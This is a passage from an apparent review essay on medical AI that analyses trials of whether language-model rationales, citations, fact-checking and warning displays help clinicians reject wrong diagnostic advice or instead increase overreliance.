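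In Gaube and colleagues' study, arrows made non-radiologists more accurate but hardly changed their confidence. Non-radiologists also rated the advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale when it came with arrows. Radiologists were more confident when they believed that the advice came from an AI, but they were not significantly more accurate.

Reviews that combine studies of trust therefore cannot show whether explanations are useful. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging, four of which linked explanations with greater trust. In one of the four, 295 physicians in Taiwan said they were more inclined to trust and use AI whose results they found easier to understand. The 2026 imaging review describes a well-designed experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. They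 preferred counterfactuals to heatmaps from two other methods. Counterfactuals are altered images that show what would have changed the AI's answer. However, the participants were not experts, and their preference does not show that counterfactuals improve diagnosis.

Clinicians may also be poor judges of whether an explanation influences them. In the dose study, doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained recommendations. In the simulation suite, physicians rated the explanations useful overall (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but their ratings of the four types did not match how much they looked at each one.

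## Experiments with clinicians shown written rationales

A written rationale can describe a finding and explain how it supports a diagnosis, which gives clinicians more to check than a heatmap does, but also more that could persuade them. Two randomised experiments, one with radiologists and one with medical students, seem to give conflicting results on whether rationales help people catch an AI's mistakes.

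### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quiz, and each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz normally offers a choice of answers, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

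- 24 worked without AI.
- 24 saw GPT-4's standard output, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible illnesses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each.
- 23 saw a single diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

| What radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
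|---|---|---|
| Standard output | +5.0 | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis | +2.5 | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Step-by-step rationale | +12.2 | +5.3 to +19.2 |

The radiologists shown step-by-step rationales were also 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the standard output (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors in the AI's predictions.

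### Where the 7.2 points came from

The two groups did not see the same advice with and without reasons. The researchers used a different prompt for each format, which sometimes changed GPT-4's diagnosis. It was right in 15 of the 20 cases in the standard format and in 16 in the step-by-step format. The standard output also averaged 63 words, so some of it included a brief rationale. The step-by-step output averaged 189 words.

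Spitzer and colleagues report how often radiologists followed right and wrong diagnoses. Working back from those percentages and the group sizes gives these counts:

| | Standard output | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 320 of 360 (88.9%) | 340 of 368 (92.4%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 34 of 120 (28.3%) | 28 of 92 (30.4%) |

Radiologists in the standard group reached a correct diagnosis by following correct AI advice in 320 of 480 decisions, or 66.7 percent. Those in the step-by-step group did so in 340 of 460, or 73.9 percent. This difference of 7.2 points accounts for the entire published advantage. About 4.5 of those points arose because the AI was right in one more case for the step-by-step group, and the rest because radiologists in that group followed correct advice slightly more often.

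Radiologists shown step-by-step rationales were no better at rejecting wrong advice than those shown the standard output. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the AI 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent in the standard group. The step-by-step group may have replaced wrong advice with the right diagnosis slightly more often. Such corrections made up about the same share of all answers in both groups, although the step-by-step group had four cases with wrong advice and the standard group had five. This evidence is weak because those cases differed between the groups.

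The radiologists' response to flawed reasoning also counts against the error-catching claim. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0 percent of the time when the step-by-step explanation was incorrect and 90.8 percent when it was correct. If they had used the explanation to judge the advice, they should have followed the advice less often when the explanation contained mistakes.

In the first of two attempts to remove the effect of the AI's accuracy, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Clinicians' accuracy was then 94.0 percent with step-by-step rationales and 89.6 percent with the standard output, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The percentages imply that only eight cases remained, so a real effect could have gone undetected. Accuracy this high also means the AI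 was right in nearly all of these cases, so this comparison cannot show whether rationales help clinicians when the AI's advice is wrong.

The second attempt was a regression on all the cases that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The step-by-step format still multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.7, so the AI's extra correct case probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Radiologists may well accept correct advice more readily when it comes with reasons, which is a benefit but is different from catching errors.

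Radiologists were worst at rejecting wrong advice when they saw a list of five diagnoses. When the first suggestion was wrong, they followed it 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. The step-by-step format therefore appears to protect against wrong advice when compared with the list, but not when compared with a single diagnosis with little explanation.

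### Medical students and prescribing questions

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, kept the AI's accuracy the same with and without a rationale. They recruited 257 medical students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital and gave each of them 15 prescribing questions, for 3,855 decisions in total. GPT-4o wrote the advice, which was right on 73.4 percent of the question bank. The students averaged 61.7 percent on a short test beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the advice with or without a rationale, and also varied whether the advice named one drug or gave percentages for the top two.

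One question described a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack and now had high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70 percent chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30 percent. In its rationale, it compared his blood results with the recommended targets and argued for starting with atorvastatin and possibly adding fenofibrate.

Students divided 100 points among five drugs, once before they saw the advice and once after. The study defines accuracy as the share of points on the correct drug, so a gain of 6.3 points is a shift in belief, not 6.3 more correct prescriptions per 100. The researchers paid students more for putting their points on the correct drug, which gave students a reason to report their beliefs honestly.

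| AI advice | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 | +4.9 to +7.7 |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 | −8.0 to −1.8 |

The effect was largest when the student's first answer conflicted with the AI's advice:

| Student's first answer | AI advice | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
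|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Rationales made students more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They raised accuracy by about 14 points when the student had been wrong and the AI was right, and lowered it by about 14 points when the student had been right and the AI was wrong.

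Khanna and colleagues estimated the strength of that pull with Bayes' rule. Suppose that a student gives the recommended drug a probability of p beforehand and believes that the AI is right with probability μ. If the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the other four drugs, her new probability should be

pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4].

The researchers used each student's probabilities before and after seeing the advice to solve for μ, the accuracy the student attributed to the AI. For example, a student who moves from 30 to 85 percent is treating the AI as right about 77 percent of the time. On average, students who saw wrong advice treated the AI as 75.8 percent accurate without a rationale and 79.2 percent accurate with one. For right advice, the figures were 83.9 and 88.2 percent. Students therefore overestimated the AI's accuracy even without a rationale, and the rationale increased the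 overestimate by three or four percentage points.

The paper attributes this to language models writing equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers. Its mathematical model assumes this, but nobody rated how persuasive the rationales were. The results fit the assumption, but would also fit rationales that were somewhat worse for wrong answers in ways the students did not notice. The students also became more certain of their answers when they saw a rationale, even when the advice was wrong.

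When the AI was wrong, rationales lowered students' accuracy both when the advice came with percentages (by 6.6 points) and when it named one drug (by 3.1 points). The published standard errors are too large to establish that these losses differ, although Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make the harm worse. Given wrong advice, students who saw percentages were more accurate than those who saw one drug, both without a rationale (18.2 against 10.4 percent) and with one (11.6 against 7.3 percent). One likely reason is that the AI's second choice was sometimes the correct drug.

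### Weighing the gains against the losses

At the AI's actual accuracy, the average effect of a rationale on the students was positive:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = +3.3 points.

The gains and losses cancel out when the AI's accuracy p satisfies

p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9, so p = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) ≈ 44%.

Both calculations treat an error that the rationale causes as exactly as bad as an error that it prevents. If a caused error does k times as much damage, the rationale does more harm than good once

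k > (0.734 × 6.3) / (0.266 × 4.9) ≈ 3.5.

The same formulas give these results for other levels of accuracy:

| AI accuracy | Average effect of the rationale | Cost ratio at which it becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | +1.8 points | 1.9 |
| 73.4% | +3.3 points | 3.5 |
| 90% | +5.2 points | 11.6 |

A ratio of 3.5 is possible in some clinical settings. A rationale that persuades a doctor to choose the better of two suitable antibiotics prevents a small harm, while one that persuades the doctor to treat the 82-year-old woman's heart failure as pneumonia could kill her. Nobody has measured whether the errors that rationales cause are more serious on average than the ones they prevent, and the answer probably differs between tasks.

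The thresholds are also imprecise. At the less favourable ends of both confidence intervals (a gain of 4.9 points and a loss of 8.0), the AI would have to be right 62 percent of the time to break even. At its actual accuracy, the tolerable cost ratio would fall to 1.7.

The figures in the table depend on the two effects staying the same as the AI's accuracy changes. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with more accurate models, which should reduce the number of harmful cases. But Khanna and colleagues expect better models to also write more persuasive rationales for their wrong answers, which would increase the loss in each of those cases.

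The break-even accuracy also depends on the user's own skill. The figures for students without rationales imply that their first answer was right on about 59 percent of the questions the AI got right but only about 31 percent of those it got wrong, so they seldom had a right answer to abandon when the AI was wrong. If specialists' first answers were right 90 percent of the time in both situations, and they responded to rationales exactly as the students did, a rationale would raise their accuracy by only 1.9 points when the AI was right and lower it by 13.1 points when the AI was wrong. The break-even accuracy would then rise to 87 percent.

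A subgroup analysis found a similar pattern. Students with above-average first answers but little confidence in them gained 3.6 points from rationales when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. The analysis was exploratory, and the statistical evidence that skill changes the effect is weak. Khanna and colleagues nonetheless propose showing rationales selectively, for example only to less skilled users. The case for this depends on whether experts respond to rationales as students do.

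### Lay people and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested people with very different amounts of medical knowledge. The Columbia-led team published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was correct on 10 of them.

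The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the AI's prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images, or a rationale. An older version of GPT-4 that could process images wrote the rationales to support a label that a separate network had already chosen. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the decision without AI to the decision with it.

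| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction with rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats rank in the same order in both columns, so the formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, rationales added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. By the same calculation as for the students, the break-even accuracy is 58 percent.

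The rationales rarely described features the mole did not have. More often, they applied a vague criterion to something only partly visible. For one harmless mole that the AI had labelled as melanoma, the text cited a mismatch between the two halves, which is a recognised warning sign. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias but found no study that had tested this directly. The experiment with lay people did test it, although the researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have given the text an unusually confident tone.

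In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy in any format. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, calls expertise a firewall.

However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 percent of cases, partly because they had no medical history or examination findings. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been no less accurate. To show whether physicians resisted the AI's errors, the study would need to report how often their final diagnoses matched the AI's wrong ones.

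The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts participants as deferential if they gave no right answers in the cases the AI got wrong. Each physician saw about 2.5 such cases. At 11.5 percent accuracy, about three-quarters of physicians would count as deferential even if they ignored the AI completely. Less skilled people would count as deferential more often for the same reason. This weakens a further comparison, in which 320 medical students did the same task and counted as deferential more often than physicians.

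Rationales did not clearly help the physicians either. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a rationale, though the difference could be due to chance. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw rationales than when they worked without AI, which may be a benefit of the rationales.

The timing of the rationale may also matter. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the rationale appeared before physicians had made their own diagnosis than when it appeared afterwards. Each of those groups had about 19 physicians, so the difference is only about four people.

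### Reasons added to a list of rare diseases

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians, from recent trainees to consultant haematologists, to diagnose five patients each with rare blood diseases, using real admission records. The physicians answered first on their own, then after seeing ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and again after seeing the model's reasoning.

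The list significantly improved the physicians' scores, but adding the reasoning did not significantly improve them further. The less experienced doctors benefited most from the list, while the haematologists did well without it. The physicians always saw the reasoning last, after the list had already helped them, which left less room for improvement. With only 140 cases, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

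Yu and colleagues call the AI's output biased when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. The odds that a physician failed to improve were about 46 times higher with such a list, and about 54 times higher once the physician had also seen the reasoning. The size of the effect is almost unknown, because the interval for the first ratio runs from 6 to more than 5,800. A high ratio is also expected, since a list that omits the correct diagnosis is unlikely to lead a physician to it. The odds ratio doesn't measure how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis, which would be the evidence that the list misled them. The reasoning didn't make up for a biased list, but it supported the diagnoses on that list.

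### Planted errors and supporting citations

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether training protects physicians from wrong advice. Their 44 participants in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

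Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose advice included planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points.

No group worked without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the lack of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. The trial is good evidence that a course of this kind does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. However, it varied the advice and not the rationale, so it cannot show whether removing the rationale would have made physicians safer. The researchers have since tested a behavioural prompt in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

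*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives some evidence about citations, which are one part of a rationale. In it, 46 physicians answered 736 case questions, first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The helpful switch rate (wrong first answers corrected by right advice) was 34 percent without a supporting citation and 77 percent with one, while the harmful switch rate (right first answers given up for wrong advice) was 8 percent without and 65 percent with.

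The citations may not have caused all of the increase. The study compared answers that had supporting citations with answers that did not, instead of adding citations at random, and wrong advice that a real source supports is probably more believable even without the citation. Still, the participants were physicians, and they often gave up right answers. An earlier study by Umerenkov and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), also found that AI-written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

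### Why the results differ

Only some of these studies compare the same advice with and without a rationale.

| Study | Participants | What differed between the conditions | Does it isolate the rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | The rationale, and sometimes the diagnosis | Partly |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | The rationale | Yes |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | 623 lay people, 153 physicians | The explanation | Yes, but physicians had little accuracy to lose |
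| Yu and colleagues | 28 physicians | The reasoning, always shown after the list | Partly |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Errors in the advice | No |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | 46 physicians | Whether a citation supported the advice, not at random | No |

The choice of comparison group accounts for much of the apparent conflict between the radiologists and the students. Spitzer and colleagues compared outputs that differed in accuracy, and more than half of the 7.2-point advantage came from that difference. The rest of the advantage came from radiologists following correct advice slightly more often when it included a rationale, as the students did.

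The two studies' results on wrong advice don't clearly conflict either. Radiologists followed wrong advice 2.1 points more often when it came with step-by-step rationales, with a rough 95 percent interval from 10 points less often to 14 points more often. The interval would be wider if it accounted for the same radiologists and cases recurring in the data. Rationales moved the students 7.7 points further towards a wrong recommendation, which is well within the rough interval for radiologists.

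The AI was right in 80 percent of the radiologists' step-by-step cases and about 73 percent of the students' questions. Given the effects that Khanna and colleagues measured, raising the AI's accuracy to 80 percent would increase the net gain from 3.3 points to 4.1. The AI's overall accuracy therefore explains little of the gap between the two studies. It matters more that Spitzer's AI was more accurate with a rationale than without one.

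A radiologist can compare a sentence about a scan with the scan itself. A student who reads that a statin is the first choice can check the blood results in the question, but has to know the guideline to challenge the conclusion. Rationales may therefore be safer when the reader can check their claims on the spot. However, the lay people could see the mole and still accepted a misleading description of it, which suggests that access to the image is not enough. No trial has given the same clinicians both kinds of task.

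**Expertise.** The radiologists had an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience, which should have helped them recognise a bad argument, but rationales did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. The physicians in the Columbia-led study were resilient, but this may only reflect how rarely they were right to begin with. In Dratsch's experiment, where the advice was unexplained, experience only partly protected the radiologists. Specialists may be harder to persuade, but they also more often start with a right answer that wrong advice could change.

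To separate those effects, a trial would have to give students and specialists the same cases and the same advice, with and without a rationale. It would also need to include enough wrong advice on cases that the specialists usually diagnose correctly on their own. None of these studies meets those conditions.

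## Experiments on making explanations safer to use

In Khanna and colleagues' study, seeing a rationale made medical students more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Researchers have tried to make rationales safer by linking each claim to a source, flagging doubtful cases, or changing whether the clinician or the AI answers first. Khanna and colleagues propose hiding the rationale in some situations. Any of these measures may take up time, or make clinicians so wary of everything on the screen that they reject good advice along with bad.

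### Linking each claim to a guideline

A long rationale is easier to check if the software breaks it into individual claims and links each one to a guideline. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) tested this format in a randomised trial of AI recommendations for cancer treatment.

Several of the same researchers had already described how such software can work, although the trial's version may differ in detail. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, define an atomic fact as the smallest statement that someone can verify on its own, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". Their system works in five steps:

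1. A language model answers a question with the help of passages retrieved from medical guidelines.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. It searches the guidelines again for each fact and labels the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

The software also links each fact to the passage that fits it best. In a test of this step, GPT-4o's first choice was the correct passage 75 percent of the time, so about one link in four would have led the reader to the wrong passage.

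In the trial, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of trust, or 21 each. Adams and colleagues found that claim-by-claim checking increased the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9 to 66.5 percent. This was a large effect of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the AI transparent.

Increasing clinicians' trust can be useful, because clinicians who distrust a good tool get nothing from it, as may have happened with the cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), which evaluates a urology chatbot that previews its sources, similarly argues that missing sources make a model less reliable in clinical use and therefore less likely to be adopted by clinicians.

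But a rise in trust makes patients safer only if clinicians come to trust right recommendations more than wrong ones. Suppose that 20 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and that clinicians trust right and wrong ones equally often. At the trial's rates, the number of right recommendations they trust would rise from about 22 to 53, and the number of wrong ones from about 5 to 13. To prevent the second increase, the display would have to remove most of the wrong recommendations or show clinicians that they are wrong.

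Vladika and colleagues' results suggest that it would not. They tested the system on questions from real tumour boards, meetings at which specialists discuss cancer patients. It hardly ever rejected a true claim, but it caught only 44 percent of the false ones. The other false claims would reach the clinician with a guideline link attached. Checking improved 40 percent of the tumour-board answers and made 6 percent worse.

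A checker for cardiology guidelines let fewer errors through. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five wrong. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, the estimated error rate was 3.2 percent (interval 0.7 to 6.7). If an answer contained seven such claims with independent errors, about one answer in five would include a wrong claim. The errors were small and easy to miss. In two answers, for example, a heart-rate threshold of 170 beats a minute had become 175, which a clinician would notice only by comparing the number with the one in the guideline.

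A guideline check, like any citation check, would miss the 82-year-old woman's penicillin allergy and the history of heart failure that the rationale for her case left out. The links also don't show that an explanation is faithful, because the software looks for supporting passages after the model has written its answer.

Reading the sources takes time too. A clinician who spent 15 seconds on each of seven claims would need 105 seconds, more than the 80 seconds that doctors in the intensive-care dose study spent on a whole patient. Many clinicians will probably see the links and not open them, and the links can then raise trust without anyone having checked the claims.

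### A traffic light beside the advice

A warning about a particular case requires less effort from the reader. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of such a warning among 72 physicians with AI training. Qazi and colleagues had found that physicians with this training can still be misled by wrong advice. Each physician in the trial worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

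The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to correct their general expectations, and an accuracy rating for each case with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the group shown the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

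This is the best evidence so far that a change to the display can protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes, but the average combines cases with right and wrong advice. Several invented combinations would all produce the same 7.6 points:

| Effect when advice is wrong | Effect when advice is right | Average in the trial, with half the advice wrong | Average if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
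| +11.2 | +4.0 | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +19.2 | −4.0 | +7.6 | −1.7 |

In the last row, the warnings make physicians so suspicious that they also reject good advice. Such a safeguard would work well in a trial with many planted errors but do harm in a hospital where errors are rare.

Physicians may also have done better because the traffic light gave them three more AI opinions on the case, rather than because they thought harder. A third group given a general reminder to be careful would have helped to separate these two possible causes.

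The accuracy of the lights depends on the models behind them. Another model may detect an error that a researcher planted but miss one that ChatGPT made by itself, because similar models may make the same mistake. The cardiology study is somewhat encouraging because its errors were the software's own. When a second model disputed a claim that the checker had accepted, the claim was wrong 27.3 percent of the time (about 3 of 11), compared with 2.2 percent for the other claims (about 2 of 89). With so few wrong claims, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

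### Who answers first

Clinicians who write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. The idea of making users of AI commit to an answer first goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which calls such steps cognitive forcing functions and argues that they can reduce overreliance.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing 70 American physicians an AI's analysis before or after they gave their own answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group of 27 physicians saw its analysis first. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers. The system could also produce a table of the physician's and the AI's diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each.

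Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85 percent and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75 percent the second group scored before seeing the AI. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a clinical decision.

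That result does not show that AI-first is the safer order. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy, and physicians may defer more when they see its answer before forming their own. Deferring to a worse AI would lower their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not report how often physicians accepted wrong advice. Scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 AI-second cases and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four.

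Asking for the clinician's answer first also created a new problem, because the physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently, but the physicians' answers influenced it anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases where the physician answered first, but only 3 percent of cases where the AI did. The AI's second opinion therefore partly repeated the physician's own, which resembles the silent echoing that Lopez and colleagues measured.

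A product could avoid this by running the AI on the case alone and hiding the result until the clinician has answered. The two opinions would then be independent of each other. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

The AI-second order took 688 seconds per case and the AI-first order 631, a difference of 57 seconds that was not statistically significant. Six physicians in the AI-second group did not always follow the instructions, for example by leaving out their own answers. Without those six, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. That figure is probably closer to the extra time the procedure takes when done properly. Some volunteers skipped steps even in a supervised one-hour session, which suggests that busy clinicians would too.

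Every physician had access to the AI's reasoning, so the trial cannot show whether the table of evidence for and against each diagnosis was useful. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the gains, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary version of the model found no significant improvement. But 32 percent of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in this one, and that gap in experience may also explain part of the difference in results.

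### Showing rationales only some of the time

Khanna and colleagues suggest two rules for hiding rationales. The software could show them only when the model is confident, or only to less skilled clinicians. Nobody has tried either rule in an experiment. The researchers calculated what each rule would have achieved by picking out the cases it would cover from the results of students who had seen rationales and students who had not.

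They report that rationales raise accuracy by 3.3 points if everyone sees them, 4.4 points under the confidence rule and 4.7 under the skill rule. However, the last two figures appear to be averages over only those decisions for which the software shows a rationale. The confidence rule covers 52 percent of cases and the skill rule covers half of the students. Everyone else gains nothing, so the averages over all decisions should be

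confidence rule: 0.52 × (0.744 × 6.8 − 0.256 × 2.5) = 2.3 points

skill rule: 0.50 × (0.734 × 7.6 − 0.266 × 3.4) = 2.3 points.

By this calculation, both rules do worse than showing every rationale. They still have an advantage that the average hides:

| Who sees a rationale | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, always | 4.6 | 1.3 | +3.3 |
| Everyone, when the AI is confident | 2.6 | 0.3 | +2.3 |
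| The less skilled half, always | 2.8 | 0.5 | +2.3 |

The selective rules are better if an error that a rationale causes does more than about twice as much damage as an error that it prevents. The case for selective display therefore depends on a ratio that nobody has measured. The paper's estimates of the money saved do not help, because they are a hundredth of what its own formula gives.

**Calibration.** When a well-calibrated model reports 85 percent confidence, it is right about 85 percent of the time. The confidence rule needs a model that is close to well calibrated, or it hides rationales more or less at random. In the simulation, the AI was right in 74.4 percent of high-confidence cases and about 73 percent of all cases, so its confidence barely predicted whether it was right. Khanna and colleagues describe the cut-off as the 85th percentile of confidence, but 52 percent of cases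 were above it, and only 15 percent can be above the 85th percentile. They may have meant a stated confidence of 85 percent, in which case the model was overconfident by at least ten points.

**Measuring competence.** The simulation sorted students by the accuracy of their first answers, using the exam's answer key. Hospitals have no such key for their patients, so Khanna and colleagues suggest using certification or past performance, but acknowledge that tracking performance would require changes to privacy rules. Skill also varies with the case, so a consultant haematologist may be a novice at reading a chest X-ray.

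Both rules also assume that clinicians would behave as the students did, but the students had no reason to read anything into a missing rationale. Clinicians would soon learn that the software omits the rationale when its confidence is low. They might then discount the advice, which could be useful, or trust the remaining rationales even more. The skill rule also withholds the reasons from the people best able to find fault with them. In the United States, it could make a product ineligible for the exemption from device regulation, because the exemption requires that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation.

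### Time and acceptance of advice

The evidence on each safeguard's costs and effects is uneven:

| Safeguard | Time | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims linked to guidelines | Clinicians' reading time not established; about ten times as much text for the model to process | Not established; trust rose overall | Not established; trust rose overall |
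| Accuracy rating and traffic light | Not established; needs three more models | Probably lower, but the 7.6-point gain covers all six cases | Could have risen or fallen |
| Clinician answers before the AI | 57 seconds more per case than AI first, or 92 without the six physicians who departed from the instructions | Not measured | Possibly lower, given the 8.9-point deficit on diagnosis and next steps |
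| Rationale shown selectively | Should save reading time | In simulation, the loss that rationales cause falls by about two-thirds to three-quarters | In simulation, the gain from rationales falls by about two-fifths |

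## Evidence from clinical practice

In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can make sure the explanation is on the screen. In a working clinic, they often don't know which advice is wrong or whether the explanation is displayed. They have to ask clinicians what they do, watch them, or reconstruct their actions from software logs and patient records.

### What clinicians ask for

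Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto about two hypothetical tools, one that warned of an imminent cardiac arrest and one that ranked emergency patients by urgency. The clinicians wanted to see which variables had led to a prediction, so that they could compare the prediction with their own judgement when the two disagreed. They also wanted a certainty score. Those in intensive care and emergency medicine had little interest in seeing similar past patients, because they would have no time to study them.

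The clinicians also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A plausible explanation can serve that purpose even if it is unfaithful. The clinicians expected to keep using a tool only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients, which is closer to validation than to explanation. All ten already knew something about machine learning. None had used the tools in question, so the interviews record preferences and not behaviour.

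### Thinking aloud about sepsis treatment

Sivaraman and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, compared clinicians' preferences with their decisions. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing fluids and vasopressors for four patients with sepsis. The AI was the same kind as in the intensive-care dose study. Each clinician treated one patient without AI, one with only a recommendation, one with a recommendation and the five variables that most influenced it, and one with a chart of alternative treatments.

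Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the variables than when they saw only the recommendation. But their choices fully matched the AI's about 42 percent of the time with each of the three displays, compared with 33 percent when they had not seen its advice. Each percentage is based on only 24 decisions, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between displays. They had also picked patients for whom the AI recommended something other than usual practice, and nobody knows which treatment was best.

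The transcripts are more informative than the percentages. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three followed it only when they were unsure, and two always accepted at least part of its advice. The other twelve negotiated. One accepted the recommended vasopressor but added fluid, and another agreed with the general plan and used the AI to decide the amount. A log that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden" would misclassify these decisions.

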